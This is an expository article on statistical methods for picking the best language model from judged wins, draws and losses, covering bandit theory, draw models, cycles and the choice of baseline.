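# Best-arm identification for ranking language models from wins, draws and losses

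## The problem of choosing one model from comparison results

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding which of several options has the highest true average value, using a limited number of noisy observations. Statisticians first studied it with options such as drug treatments and varieties of grain, but the options can also be language models. An evaluator choosing one model from many can show a judge two models' answers to the same prompt, record which answer won or that they drew, and repeat until the money runs out or the evidence is good enough.

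Suppose a team wants to deploy one of 20 models to answer its customers' questions. It has several thousand old questions to use as prompts and money for 1,000 judgments. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so an even split gives each pair about five comparisons. If one model's answers beat another's 55% of the time in the long run, the better model still loses a best-of-five about 41% of the time. An even split also uses most of the judgments on pairs that matter little to the choice, since 136 of the 190 pairs contain none of the top three models. The team would do better to concentrate on the comparisons that help identify the best model, but it does not know in advance which ones those are.

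### How one comparison works

In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt from the pool. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picks a winner or declares a draw. Evaluators commonly score a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Visitors who cannot decide can press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. The site is now called Arena, and its *How It Works* describes the same sequence, with the models' names revealed after the vote.

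When the judge is a language model, its instructions must include the rules. *WorkFactory* (2026) gives such instructions for comparing two pieces of professional work. The judge must answer A, B or tie, must not guess which model produced which submission, and must not favor either one for its position. It may call a tie only if the two are "genuinely equivalent overall" or the evidence cannot support a preference, and not merely because they have different strengths. This rule is stricter than a button for visitors who are unsure, and judges following these two rules could report quite different numbers of draws on the same answers.

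A judge can grade multiple-choice answers against a key, but there is no key for a request to draft a letter or summarize a complaint. To grade those answers, judges would have to invent a scale, apply it consistently to hundreds of answers, and all use the same one. Chiang and colleagues chose votes between two answers because they could not expect thousands of visitors to share a grading standard. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) cites earlier studies in which absolute ratings suffered from annotator bias, high variance and the influence of whatever the annotator had rated just before.

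Comparison seems to have the same advantage when the judges are language models. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tested such judges on web development work, found that their verdicts agreed with the reference preferences consistently better when they compared two results than when they graded each one alone. Agreement also rose substantially for every judge when the researchers left out cases where the reference verdict was a tie, so these judges go wrong most on draws.

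A comparison does not show how much better the winning answer was, and the winner may still be a poor answer (hence the "both are bad" button). People also disagree about which answer is better. In *GDPval* (2025), experts who compared work products from their own occupations agreed with one another 71% of the time, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. At that rate, comparing each of 20 models with the same opponent on GDPval's 220 public tasks would take more than 4,400 hours, or over two years of one expert's working time. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

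### The vocabulary of bandits

The theory takes its terms from a gambler facing slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each of which pays out randomly around an unknown average. Each machine is an *arm*, which here corresponds to a candidate model. *Pulling* or *sampling* an arm means taking one noisy observation of it, such as the verdict on one of the model's answers. Let μᵢ be the true average of arm i and μ* the highest of these averages. The *gap* of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, so if the best model has a true win rate of 0.60, a model with a true win rate of 0.58 has a gap of 0.02. When sampling ends, the procedure selects one arm, called its *recommendation*.

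Gaps determine how hard the problem is. Telling two averages apart takes a number of samples of order 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the work. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, extended this to many arms: the samples needed are of the order of the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the arms, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of their number. (In the version of the sum used here, the best arm counts too, with its lead over the runner-up as its gap.)

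If the runner-up among the team's 20 models trails the best by 0.02 and the other 18 trail by 0.20, that formula gives 2,500 for each of the top two and 25 for each of the others, for a total of 5,450. If every model had to receive the same number of samples, all 20 would need 2,500, for a total of 50,000. The theory leaves out constants, so neither total predicts the actual number of samples needed, but their ratio gives a fair idea of how much sampling could be saved. The saving comes from the 18 weaker models, each of which a few dozen observations could rule out.

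*Adaptive allocation* is an attempt to achieve that saving without knowing the gaps. After each observation or batch, the procedure uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. If the best model does badly early on by chance, a procedure that relies too heavily on early results stops sampling it and never corrects the mistake. Many procedures estimate the ideal division of the budget as they go and adjust their sampling toward it. In *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, Li and Wan (2026) prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, a procedure whose sampling shares converge to this ideal has a probability of error that falls more slowly than exponentially as the budget grows, even if the procedure is sure to find the best arm eventually. Equal allocation does achieve an exponential fall. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for equal sampling restores the exponential rate and, with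 three or more arms, can beat equal sampling alone. These results apply to very large budgets, and Li and Wan note that procedures that adjust toward the estimated ideal often do well with ordinary ones.

### Finding the best arm and earning reward

In best-arm identification, only the final recommendation counts. This differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing. Each pull then provides both information and income, so the gambler has to balance trying different machines against staying with the one that looks best.

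Audibert and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of product trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, results during the trial matter because each patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed. A cosmetics company tests its products before it sells any, so it cares only about the quality of the product it finally sells. A team judging answers to old questions is in the cosmetics company's position, because no customer reads the bad answers and a judgment costs the same whichever model wins. If the team instead tried its candidate models on live customers, it would be closer to the medical trial.

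The distinction affects which algorithm to use. A good reward-earning algorithm soon puts nearly all its pulls on the arm that looks best, which leaves few for checking whether the runner-up is worse. Audibert and colleagues cite a proof that the error in such algorithms' final recommendations can shrink no faster than some power of the number of pulls. With algorithms built for identification, this error can shrink exponentially.

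### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

A team can limit either the number of observations or the risk of a wrong answer. In the *fixed-budget* setting, the team sets the number of observations in advance, and the procedure is designed to minimize the probability of recommending the wrong model. The team with 1,000 judgments is in this setting. In the *fixed-confidence* setting, which statisticians usually call fixed precision, the team sets the probability of error it will tolerate, say 5%, and the procedure is designed to stay within that limit using as few observations as possible. The procedure therefore needs a rule for when to stop.

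With a fixed budget, the number of comparisons is known in advance, but the risk of choosing the wrong model is not. Fixed confidence limits that risk, but the number of comparisons is unknown and can be very large when two models are nearly level, since it grows without limit as the gap shrinks toward zero. Statisticians encountered this problem early. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) explain in *Review on Ranking and Selection* that the usual solution is to set an "indifference zone", the smallest difference worth detecting. The procedure is then guaranteed to find the best option only when it leads all others by at least that much. A related guarantee is that the procedure will, with high probability, return some option within that distance of the best. Most teams would be content with this, since a model half a point behind the best is still a reasonable choice.

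Chick, Li and Hong (2026) argue in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* that neither the 5% error rate nor the budget of 1,000 should be the starting point. They ask whether the tolerated error should be the same when an observation costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000. In their third setting, the team puts a money value on the loss from deploying an inferior model, adds the cost of sampling, and minimizes the expected total. This calculation determines both the budget and the error rate. The approach is attractive for model selection because a judgment can cost a fraction of a cent or take an hour of a specialist's time, but the team has to decide how much a point of win rate is worth to it.

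### What a procedure decides and what it pays for

Chick and colleagues describe any selection procedure by its rules for allocating samples, stopping, and making the final selection. For language models, the allocation rule covers both the prompt and the model or pair of models to test on it. Published methods usually focus on choosing the prompt, choosing the models, or deciding when to stop, and leave the other two to chance or to a preset budget.

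Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, choose the prompts. For each one, the judge compares every candidate's answer with that of one fixed baseline model. Mohankumar and Khapra choose the pair of models and draw the prompt at random. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, receive prompts at random and choose a pair based on each one, because they want to learn which model is best for each kind of prompt. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, choose one model at a time and run it, with no opponent, on benchmark questions it has not yet answered.

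These methods also count costs in different units.

| Method | What it chooses | One unit of cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmazkeser and colleagues | Prompt | One judged prompt, with a verdict for every candidate against the baseline | Win, draw or loss |
| Mohankumar and Khapra | Pair of systems | One human comparison of one pair | Win, draw or loss |
| Roy and colleagues | Pair of models for a given prompt | One comparison of one pair | Win or loss |
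| Tolochinsky and colleagues | Model | One model's answer to one question | Right or wrong |

For the team with 20 candidates, 1,000 verdicts could mean 1,000 prompts with one pair judged on each, or 50 prompts with all 20 candidates judged against a baseline. A method that counts judged prompts would count the second plan as 50, although the judge still has to read 1,000 pairs of answers. A claim to have halved the amount of judging therefore means little unless readers know which unit was counted.

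Which unit matters depends on whether judging or producing the answers costs more. With GDPval's experts, nearly all the money is spent on judging. For agents that carry out long tasks, producing the answers can be the main expense. Tolochinsky and colleagues cite a cost of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and roughly $40,000 for a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks. In such cases, a method that needs fewer judgments but still requires every candidate to answer every prompt would not reduce the main expense.

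### From crop trials to language models

The problem predates the present use of the word "bandit". In the 1940s, researchers comparing grain yields or drug treatments commonly tested whether all the averages were equal. A test that found a difference did not show which option was best, and according to Hong and colleagues, Paulson first raised that question in 1949. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer showed how to choose the number of observations needed to reach a desired probability of a correct ranking, given the differences one wants to detect. Researchers in the field, which became known as *ranking and selection*, still judge procedures by their "probability of correct selection". Early procedures took observations in batches because a field trial takes a season. From the 1990s, computer simulation made it quick to produce observations one at a time, and sequential procedures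 spread.

Machine learning researchers pursued the same goal as a bandit problem. A 2010 paper by Audibert and colleagues introduced the sum of 1/Δᵢ² and two algorithms with error rates close to the best possible. Hong and colleagues note that ranking and selection usually assumes normally distributed observations with unknown variances, while best-arm identification usually assumes observations that are bounded or have similarly thin tails. Wins, draws and losses scored between 0 and 1 are bounded, so they fit the second assumption.

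Mohankumar and Khapra applied this line of work to text generation in 2022. They used *dueling bandits*, in which each pull selects two arms and reveals only which one won. They ran 13 such algorithms on 13 existing datasets of human judgments. The datasets covered translation, summarization, paraphrase, grammar correction and turning data into text, and each included 7 to 28 systems. They measured how many judgments each algorithm needed before it identified the right system in at least 190 of 200 runs and stayed at or above that level.

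The best algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer judgments on average than an even split over all pairs, but the saving varied widely. With the 28 systems of the paraphrase collection, RMED needed 24,132 judgments and the even split 825,211, a saving of 97%. On Finnish-to-English translation, RMED needed 1,707 and the even split 2,837, a saving of 40%. RMED saved the most when there were many systems, because the judgments needed grew with the square of the number of systems for the even split, but roughly in proportion to that number for RMED. On the Finnish collection, five of the seven best dueling algorithms, though all adaptive, came within 200 judgments of the even split or did worse. RMED's success also fits the theory a little awkwardly, because the algorithm was designed to minimize regret during play, not to identify a winner.

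These were simulations on recorded verdicts. The paraphrase collection holds only 151,148 judgments, far fewer than the even split used, so the runs must have reused verdicts many times. A team choosing a model also cannot use this measure to decide when to stop, because calculating it requires already knowing the right answer.

Mohankumar and Khapra reduced the number of human judgments further by using automatic metrics, which are programs that score text. They used the metrics to remove weak systems at the start, and had people judge only the cases where the metric's prediction was uncertain. With the best metric, this cut the number of judgments by another 89% on average, to a few hundred in most collections. The reduction depended heavily on the metric. On one grammar-correction collection, the same scheme with a different metric raised the number of judgments needed from 9,364 to 9,995.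 For summarization, existing metrics predicted human preferences so badly that Mohankumar and Khapra left that collection out of this part of the study. They advise labeling a few examples by hand first, and relying on people alone if the metric does little better than chance.

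## From wins, draws and losses to a definition of the best model

Slot machine payouts can be averaged directly because they are amounts of money, but a comparison of two language models gives only a win, draw or loss. To define a model's true average, the evaluator has to decide how to score a draw, which opponents to include and which prompts to use. These choices can change which model is best, even with unlimited data and a perfect judge.

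### What a draw is worth

Suppose a model meets an opponent on n prompts and records W wins, D draws and L losses. Under the usual scoring of 1, 1/2 and 0, its win rate is its average score:

win rate = (W + D/2) / n

As n grows, this approaches the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The two opponents' win rates always add up to 1, and a model's win rate exceeds 1/2 exactly when it wins more often than it loses. (The name can mislead, since a model that draws every comparison has a win rate of 0.5 without ever winning.)

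Now suppose two candidates, X and Y, each face the same baseline model on the same 100 prompts. X has 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses, while Y has 62 wins and 38 losses. With half credit for draws, X's win rate is 0.60 and Y's is 0.62, so Y is better. If the evaluator drops the draws instead, X's win rate is 30 out of 40, or 0.75, and Y's is still 0.62, so X is better.

The two rules make different assumptions about the 60 prompts on which X drew. If the judge had to pick a winner on each, X would score 0.60 by winning half of them and 0.75 by winning three quarters, the same share it won of the prompts already decided. An evaluator could check which assumption is closer to the truth by making the judge pick a winner on a sample of the drawn prompts.

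The choice also depends on how bad a loss is. If the baseline is the model the team uses now, switching to X would give customers a worse answer on 10 prompts in 100, and switching to Y would do so on 38. A team worried about complaints could reasonably choose X even though Y has the higher win rate.

Some scoring rules also give more weight to clearer wins. Chiang and colleagues used an automated benchmark that compared each model with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 350 prompts, and they counted a significant win or loss three times and every other verdict once. If 10 of X's 30 wins were significant and no other verdict was, this rule would raise X's score to 0.67 and put it ahead of Y.

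### Four definitions of "best"

If every model faces the same baseline, the natural choice is the model with the highest win rate against it. If all the models face each other, the evaluator can choose the one with the highest average win rate against its rivals, called the *Borda winner* in the voting literature. Another option is the *Condorcet winner*, a model that wins more often than it loses against every other model, so its win rate against each is above 1/2. The evaluator can also fit a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, that gives each language model a single strength score, and choose the language model with the highest score.

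These definitions can give different best models even when there are only three candidates and no draws. Suppose P beats Q and R with probability 0.51 each, and Q beats R with probability 0.90. Each row of the table gives one model's true win rates.

| | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.510 |
| Q | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| R | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.295 |

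P is the Condorcet winner, but Q has by far the highest average. With R as the baseline, Q wins by 0.90 to 0.51. With Q as the baseline, P wins because it is the only model that beats Q. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes another old rule, which ranks models by how many rivals they beat. P also ranks first under this rule, as a Condorcet winner always does.

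More data would not settle this disagreement, because the table already contains the true probabilities. The choice depends on what the team needs the model for. If it is replacing R, it should choose Q, whose answers beat R's more often than P's do. If its customers will compare its product with each competitor's, it may prefer P, which loses to neither Q nor R.

The average also depends on which models are in the pool. Without R, P has the higher average, 0.51 against 0.49. Adding a few more models as weak as R increases Q's lead, although P and Q have not changed. A Condorcet winner stays the winner when other models leave the pool, but it can be much harder to find. P is only 0.01 above an even split against Q, so by the 1/Δ² rule detecting its advantage takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, compared with on the order of 30 for Q's lead of 0.185 in the average.

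### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with twice its opponent's strength therefore wins two times out of three. Ernst Zermelo published the idea in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Only the ratios of strengths matter, so multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change any prediction. Leaderboards usually report strengths on the scale of chess ratings, 400 × log₁₀ πᵢ plus a constant, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

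A program estimates the strengths by searching for the values that make the recorded results most probable. An evaluator can then use the strengths to compare models that were never matched against each other. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

If real preferences followed this rule exactly, the choice of definition would not matter. The strongest model would beat every rival, have the highest average win rate and do best against any baseline. P, Q and R break the rule badly. P is almost level with both Q and R, so Q and R should be almost level too, but Q beats R 90% of the time. When the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, it ranks Q first and predicts that Q beats P 63% of the time, although Q actually loses to P slightly more often than it wins.

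The fit also depends on which models were compared with each other. If Q and R are never compared, the remaining results fit the formula perfectly and P ranks first. An adaptive procedure compares some pairs more than others, so when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry rule, its choice of pairs can affect which model has the highest fitted score.

### Adding draws to the model

Bradley and Terry's formula does not account for draws. Arena usually adds half of each pair's draws to each side's wins and then fits the formula as before. Two older extensions give draws a probability of their own.

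P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a threshold in 1967. The judge perceives some difference in quality between two answers, but can name a winner only if it is large enough. With a parameter κ of at least 1, which grows with the threshold,

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + κπⱼ)

P(draw) = (κ² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / [(πᵢ + κπⱼ)(κπᵢ + πⱼ)]

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a draw proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With a draw parameter ν of at least 0,

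P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(draw) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

At κ = 1 or ν = 0, draws disappear and both reduce to Bradley-Terry. (LLM Selector, the prompt-choosing method of Durmazkeser and colleagues, has a draw parameter too.)

Davidson's square root justifies counting a draw as half a win. The probability of a whole set of results is the product of the probabilities of the individual verdicts. Each win by i contributes a factor of πᵢ to the numerator, and each draw between i and j contributes √πᵢ × √πⱼ, so πᵢ is raised to the power of i's wins plus half its draws. The rest of the formula uses only the total number of draws and the number of comparisons between each pair. Beyond those counts, the fitted strengths depend on each model's verdicts only through its score, with a draw counted as half a win. Davidson also proved that if all pairs meet equally often, his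 strengths rank the models in the order of those scores. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, sets out the proof and notes that Rao and Kupper's model does not always have this property.

Edwards also takes up an objection by the statistician H. A. David. When only two players meet, Davidson's estimate of their relative strength is the ratio of wins to losses, however many draws there are. If one player wins 48 games and loses 24, with no draws, the estimated ratio is 2. If the same player instead wins 32, draws 32 and loses 8, the ratio is 4, even though the score is still 48 to 24 when a draw counts as half a win. Edwards finds this undesirable because many draws ought to suggest players of similar strength. He proposes estimating the strengths first, in a way that agrees with half credit for draws, and then estimating the draw parameter.

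Davidson's model can rank X and Y either way, depending on how ν is set. With one ν for all comparisons, the fit follows the half-credit scores and puts Y first. If each candidate has its own ν, the fit follows the ratio of wins to losses and puts X first, because X's ratio is 3 to 1 and Y's is about 1.6 to 1. So the model supports half credit only if we assume that all pairs have the same tendency to draw.

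Half credit also implies a particular draw rate. The Elo system, which chess and football federations use, adjusts ratings after each game and scores a draw as 1/2. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019), Szczecinski and Djebbi show that these adjustments amount to fitting Davidson's model with ν = 2. Two equal players draw with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is one half at ν = 2. The outcome probabilities are the same as if each game consisted of two independent hidden rounds, where a player wins the game by winning both rounds and draws by winning one. A player with a predicted score of 0.6 therefore has a 36% chance of winning, a 48% chance of drawing and a 16% chance of losing.

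Few competitions have that many draws. In the English football seasons that Szczecinski and Djebbi studied, about a quarter of games ended in draws, which suggests a ν of about 0.7. More realistic values improved their predictions, but usually only slightly.

No single draw parameter fits Arena data well. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted 30 versions of these models to 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were draws. The original Davidson and Rao-Kupper models had errors of over 10% on draws. Letting the tendency to draw vary between pairs reduced the errors about a hundredfold, so it evidently does vary, contrary to the assumption behind half credit. Even so, the top chatbots' ranks were stable across the 12 versions whose rankings the paper compared in detail, and most changes were lower down. The treatment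 of draws therefore seems to have mattered little for picking the best model from that many votes.

### Equal models or easy prompts

In both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's, draws are most likely between equally strong competitors. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for language models, using three sets of Arena votes, about 160,000 in all, covering text, web search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

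Draws had almost nothing to do with how close two models' ratings were. They were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest rating differences. The prompt mattered more. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Two models that can both name the capital of France will give the same answer, however much they differ on harder questions.

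They also went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the current ratings before updating them. Ignoring draws when updating raised the accuracy of four rating systems by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. Elo gained the most on average, but its accuracy on the search data rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%.

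Some features of Arena may exaggerate the result. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) note that the site tends to match models of similar rank, which makes any effect of large differences between models harder to see. What counts as a draw also varies. Moondra and colleagues leave out votes for "both are bad", and only 18% of their remaining votes are draws.

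The advice to ignore draws is less convincing for a team with a fixed set of prompts. On Arena, every pair of models gets different prompts, so a model can collect draws because it happened to get easy ones. X and Y answered the same prompts against the same baseline, so easy prompts cannot explain why X drew 60 times and Y never did. Most of the difference must come from the models. X might be a new version of the baseline that often gives nearly the same answer. In that case the draws are informative, because they show that switching to X would change little on most prompts.

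### Cycles

There may be no Condorcet winner, even if the judge ranks the answers consistently on every prompt. Suppose a third of the prompts favor A over B over C, a third favor B over C over A, and a third favor C over A over B. Then A beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds and C beats A on two thirds. In this *cycle*, each model has an average win rate of 0.5.

A judge can also be inconsistent on a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, by having a language model judge each pair in four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three models were close in quality. Those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo were inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would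 produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing. Part of the inconsistency came from the order in which the judges saw the answers, and allowing ties made the judges more inconsistent.

Most of this disappeared in the averages. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the whole benchmark, with GPT-4-Turbo judging each pair of answers in both orders, they found no cycles among the models' overall win rates. At least one model was therefore ahead of, or level with, every other. When the judge saw each pair only once, in random order, a few cycles appeared. The evidence covers one benchmark and two judges that are now old, but it suggests that cycles are a smaller obstacle to naming a best model than the verdicts on single prompts imply.

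Draws can produce a milder kind of apparent contradiction, in which A draws with B and B draws with C, but A beats C. These results can be consistent if the judge misses small differences, as in Rao and Kupper's model. A can be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, with only the combined difference large enough for the judge to notice. Huang and colleagues treat this pattern as an inconsistency, along with cycles.

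To reduce contradictions, Huang and colleagues have a language model reword each prompt in several ways, judge all pairs on every version, and discard the versions with too many cycles before fitting a ranking. Their reason is that Bradley-Terry and Davidson scores force every set of results into a single order, which can distort the ranking when the results contain many cycles. However, cycles are most common when answers are close in quality, so the filter may remove prompts on which the leading models are hardest to separate. The ranking then applies to a different set of prompts from the one the team started with.

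### The choice of baseline

Even without cycles, the ranking can change with the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, once with each model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and on average 61% kept the same place between any two rankings. They attribute the changes to preferences that are not fully transitive. For example, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. GPT-4-Turbo should then have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72. A difference that small could also be due to chance. So could many of the changes of place, since neighbors in a ranking of 20 are often nearly level.

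The largest study of baselines is *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). It compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark with five judges, which produced more than 866,000 verdicts. It then checked how well a ranking based on a single baseline reproduced the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and the ranking based on it put about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22, with about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Very weak baselines also did badly.

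The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two candidates both lose to the baseline on a prompt, the verdicts do not show which of them was better. An average pair of candidates received different verdicts on 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline, and on 61% with o3-mini, the most informative baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one candidate does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, that requires 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

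A poorly chosen baseline like this wastes data, but more prompts can make up for it. More prompts cannot fix the problem with P, Q and R, because there the choice of baseline changes which model is best. The published rankings probably reflect both problems, but the studies do not show how much each contributes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid an arbitrary baseline if they can, and otherwise to pick a mediocre one and report how often it separates the candidates. Evaluators can instead compare every pair of models. Xu and colleagues found that comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 0.82 to 0.86, but 20 models then require 190 pairings per prompt instead of 19. For a team that already uses one of the models, that model is a natural choice of baseline, because the team wants to know whether a new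 model would improve on it. The resulting ranking is useful even if another baseline would give a different order.

### One best model or several

All of these definitions also depend on the mix of prompts. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, a study of win-or-loss verdicts without draws. If p(x) is the share of prompt x in the mix the evaluator cares about, and r(x) is the probability that one model beats another on it, the target win rate is

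μ = Σ p(x) r(x)

With two equally common prompts and winning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, μ is 0.75, and the same model is better whatever the mix of the two prompts. But suppose A beats B on 60% of English prompts and 35% of Spanish ones. A is better overall if more than 60% of the prompts are in English, and B is better if fewer are. Neither is the best model in general, and a public leaderboard ranks them for its own visitors' mix of languages.

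Moondra and colleagues looked for such reversals in about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and separate rankings to votes grouped by language, language family and task. The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes. Its top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for individual language families. One of the five, Grok-4, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Grouping by task alone made much less difference.

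Some of this movement must be noise, because the researchers ranked any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes cannot put 52 models in a reliable order. They also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which favors rankings for small groups. Random groups of votes produced smaller score differences than language groups did, so language probably has a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

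Moondra and colleagues propose a small collection of rankings as an alternative to a single leaderboard. Five rankings cover 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it with enough confidence. A ranking and its exact reverse, with wide enough gaps between the scores, would cover nearly every vote without showing which model is better.

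The best choice for the team with 20 candidates depends on whether it can use more than one model. If it must deploy a single model for everyone, there is still a best one, provided the test prompts match the mix its customers send. If it can send Spanish questions to one model and English questions to another, it has two best arms to identify, using only Spanish prompts for the first and only English prompts for the second.

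## Identifying the best model versus estimating every win rate

Once the team has defined "best", it can use its 1,000 judgments either to estimate all 20 win rates as precisely as possible or to find the model with the highest win rate. Precise enough estimates would also show which model is best, but the team would have used many of its judgments to get precise figures for models it will never deploy. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to human evaluations of translation, which usually score every system on every text. They advise evaluators to decide first whether they care about all the models equally or mainly about the top ones.

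### Identification probability

Let i* be the model with the highest true win rate, assuming there is only one, and let î be the model that a procedure returns when its budget runs out. The *identification probability* is

P(î = i*)

The true win rates are fixed in this formula. The randomness comes from the prompts the procedure draws and any other random choices it makes, so the probability describes the procedure, not one particular result. Tolochinsky and colleagues aim to maximize this probability for a given budget.

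To estimate how often a procedure identifies the best model, researchers use data where a judge has already compared every model on every prompt, so they know which model is best. They hide the verdicts, let the procedure uncover only as many as its budget allows, and record the share of repeated runs in which it returns the best model. In *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) draw a fresh pool of prompts from a benchmark for each run and test every budget from one prompt to the whole pool. Plotting the share against the budget gives a curve for each method, and the curves of two methods can cross. On 6 of the 23 datasets that Durmazkeser and colleagues tested later, a simpler rule was ahead of theirs early on, though never beyond the first 16% of the budget.

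With R runs, the estimate has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/R), which is about 1.5 percentage points when P is 0.95 and R is 200. A method that succeeds in all 200 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5%. The result also depends on the gaps between the models in that dataset, so it may not hold for a team's own candidates.

A Bayesian analysis gives a similar-sounding quantity, the *posterior probability* that a particular model is best. The analysis starts from a prior belief about the true win rates and updates it using the verdicts already observed, which it treats as fixed. A team can calculate this probability from its own partly judged data, but the result depends on the assumptions.

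LLM Selector, for example, multiplies each model's weight after every verdict by the probability that the best model would get that verdict against the baseline. Suppose it assumes 0.5 for a win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.3 for a loss. After 100 prompts, one candidate has 50 wins, 20 draws and 30 losses, and its only rival has 45, 20 and 35. The leader's posterior probability is then 93%. A normal approximation with independent verdicts and no prior preference between the two gives 79% for the same data. (LLM Selector uses its posterior to choose prompts, and in the end returns the model with the highest observed win rate.)

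A high posterior probability that a model is best does not guarantee a high probability of identifying the best model. If two models are almost equal, a team that stops as soon as one has a 95% posterior probability of being best will pick the worse one nearly half the time, because either model can reach 95% by chance.

### Best on the pool or best in general

"Best" can mean best on the prompts in the pool, or best on the wider population of prompts that the pool came from. Tolochinsky and colleagues use the pool. If sᵢⱼ is model i's score on prompt j and there are N prompts, the model's true average is

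μᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

This average is the target itself, so judging the whole pool identifies the best model with certainty, provided that each score is fixed. If the judge could score the same answer differently on a second reading, or the model could give a different answer, one full pass no longer guarantees finding the best model.

If the target is a model's average over the population, judging every item in the pool still leaves some uncertainty. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, point out that this average remains unknown even when every benchmark score is known. They still use the full-benchmark average as the target in their experiments because there is nothing better to check against. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) distinguishes the randomness in drawing the pool from the population and the randomness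 in drawing a sample from the pool, and judging the whole pool removes only the second.

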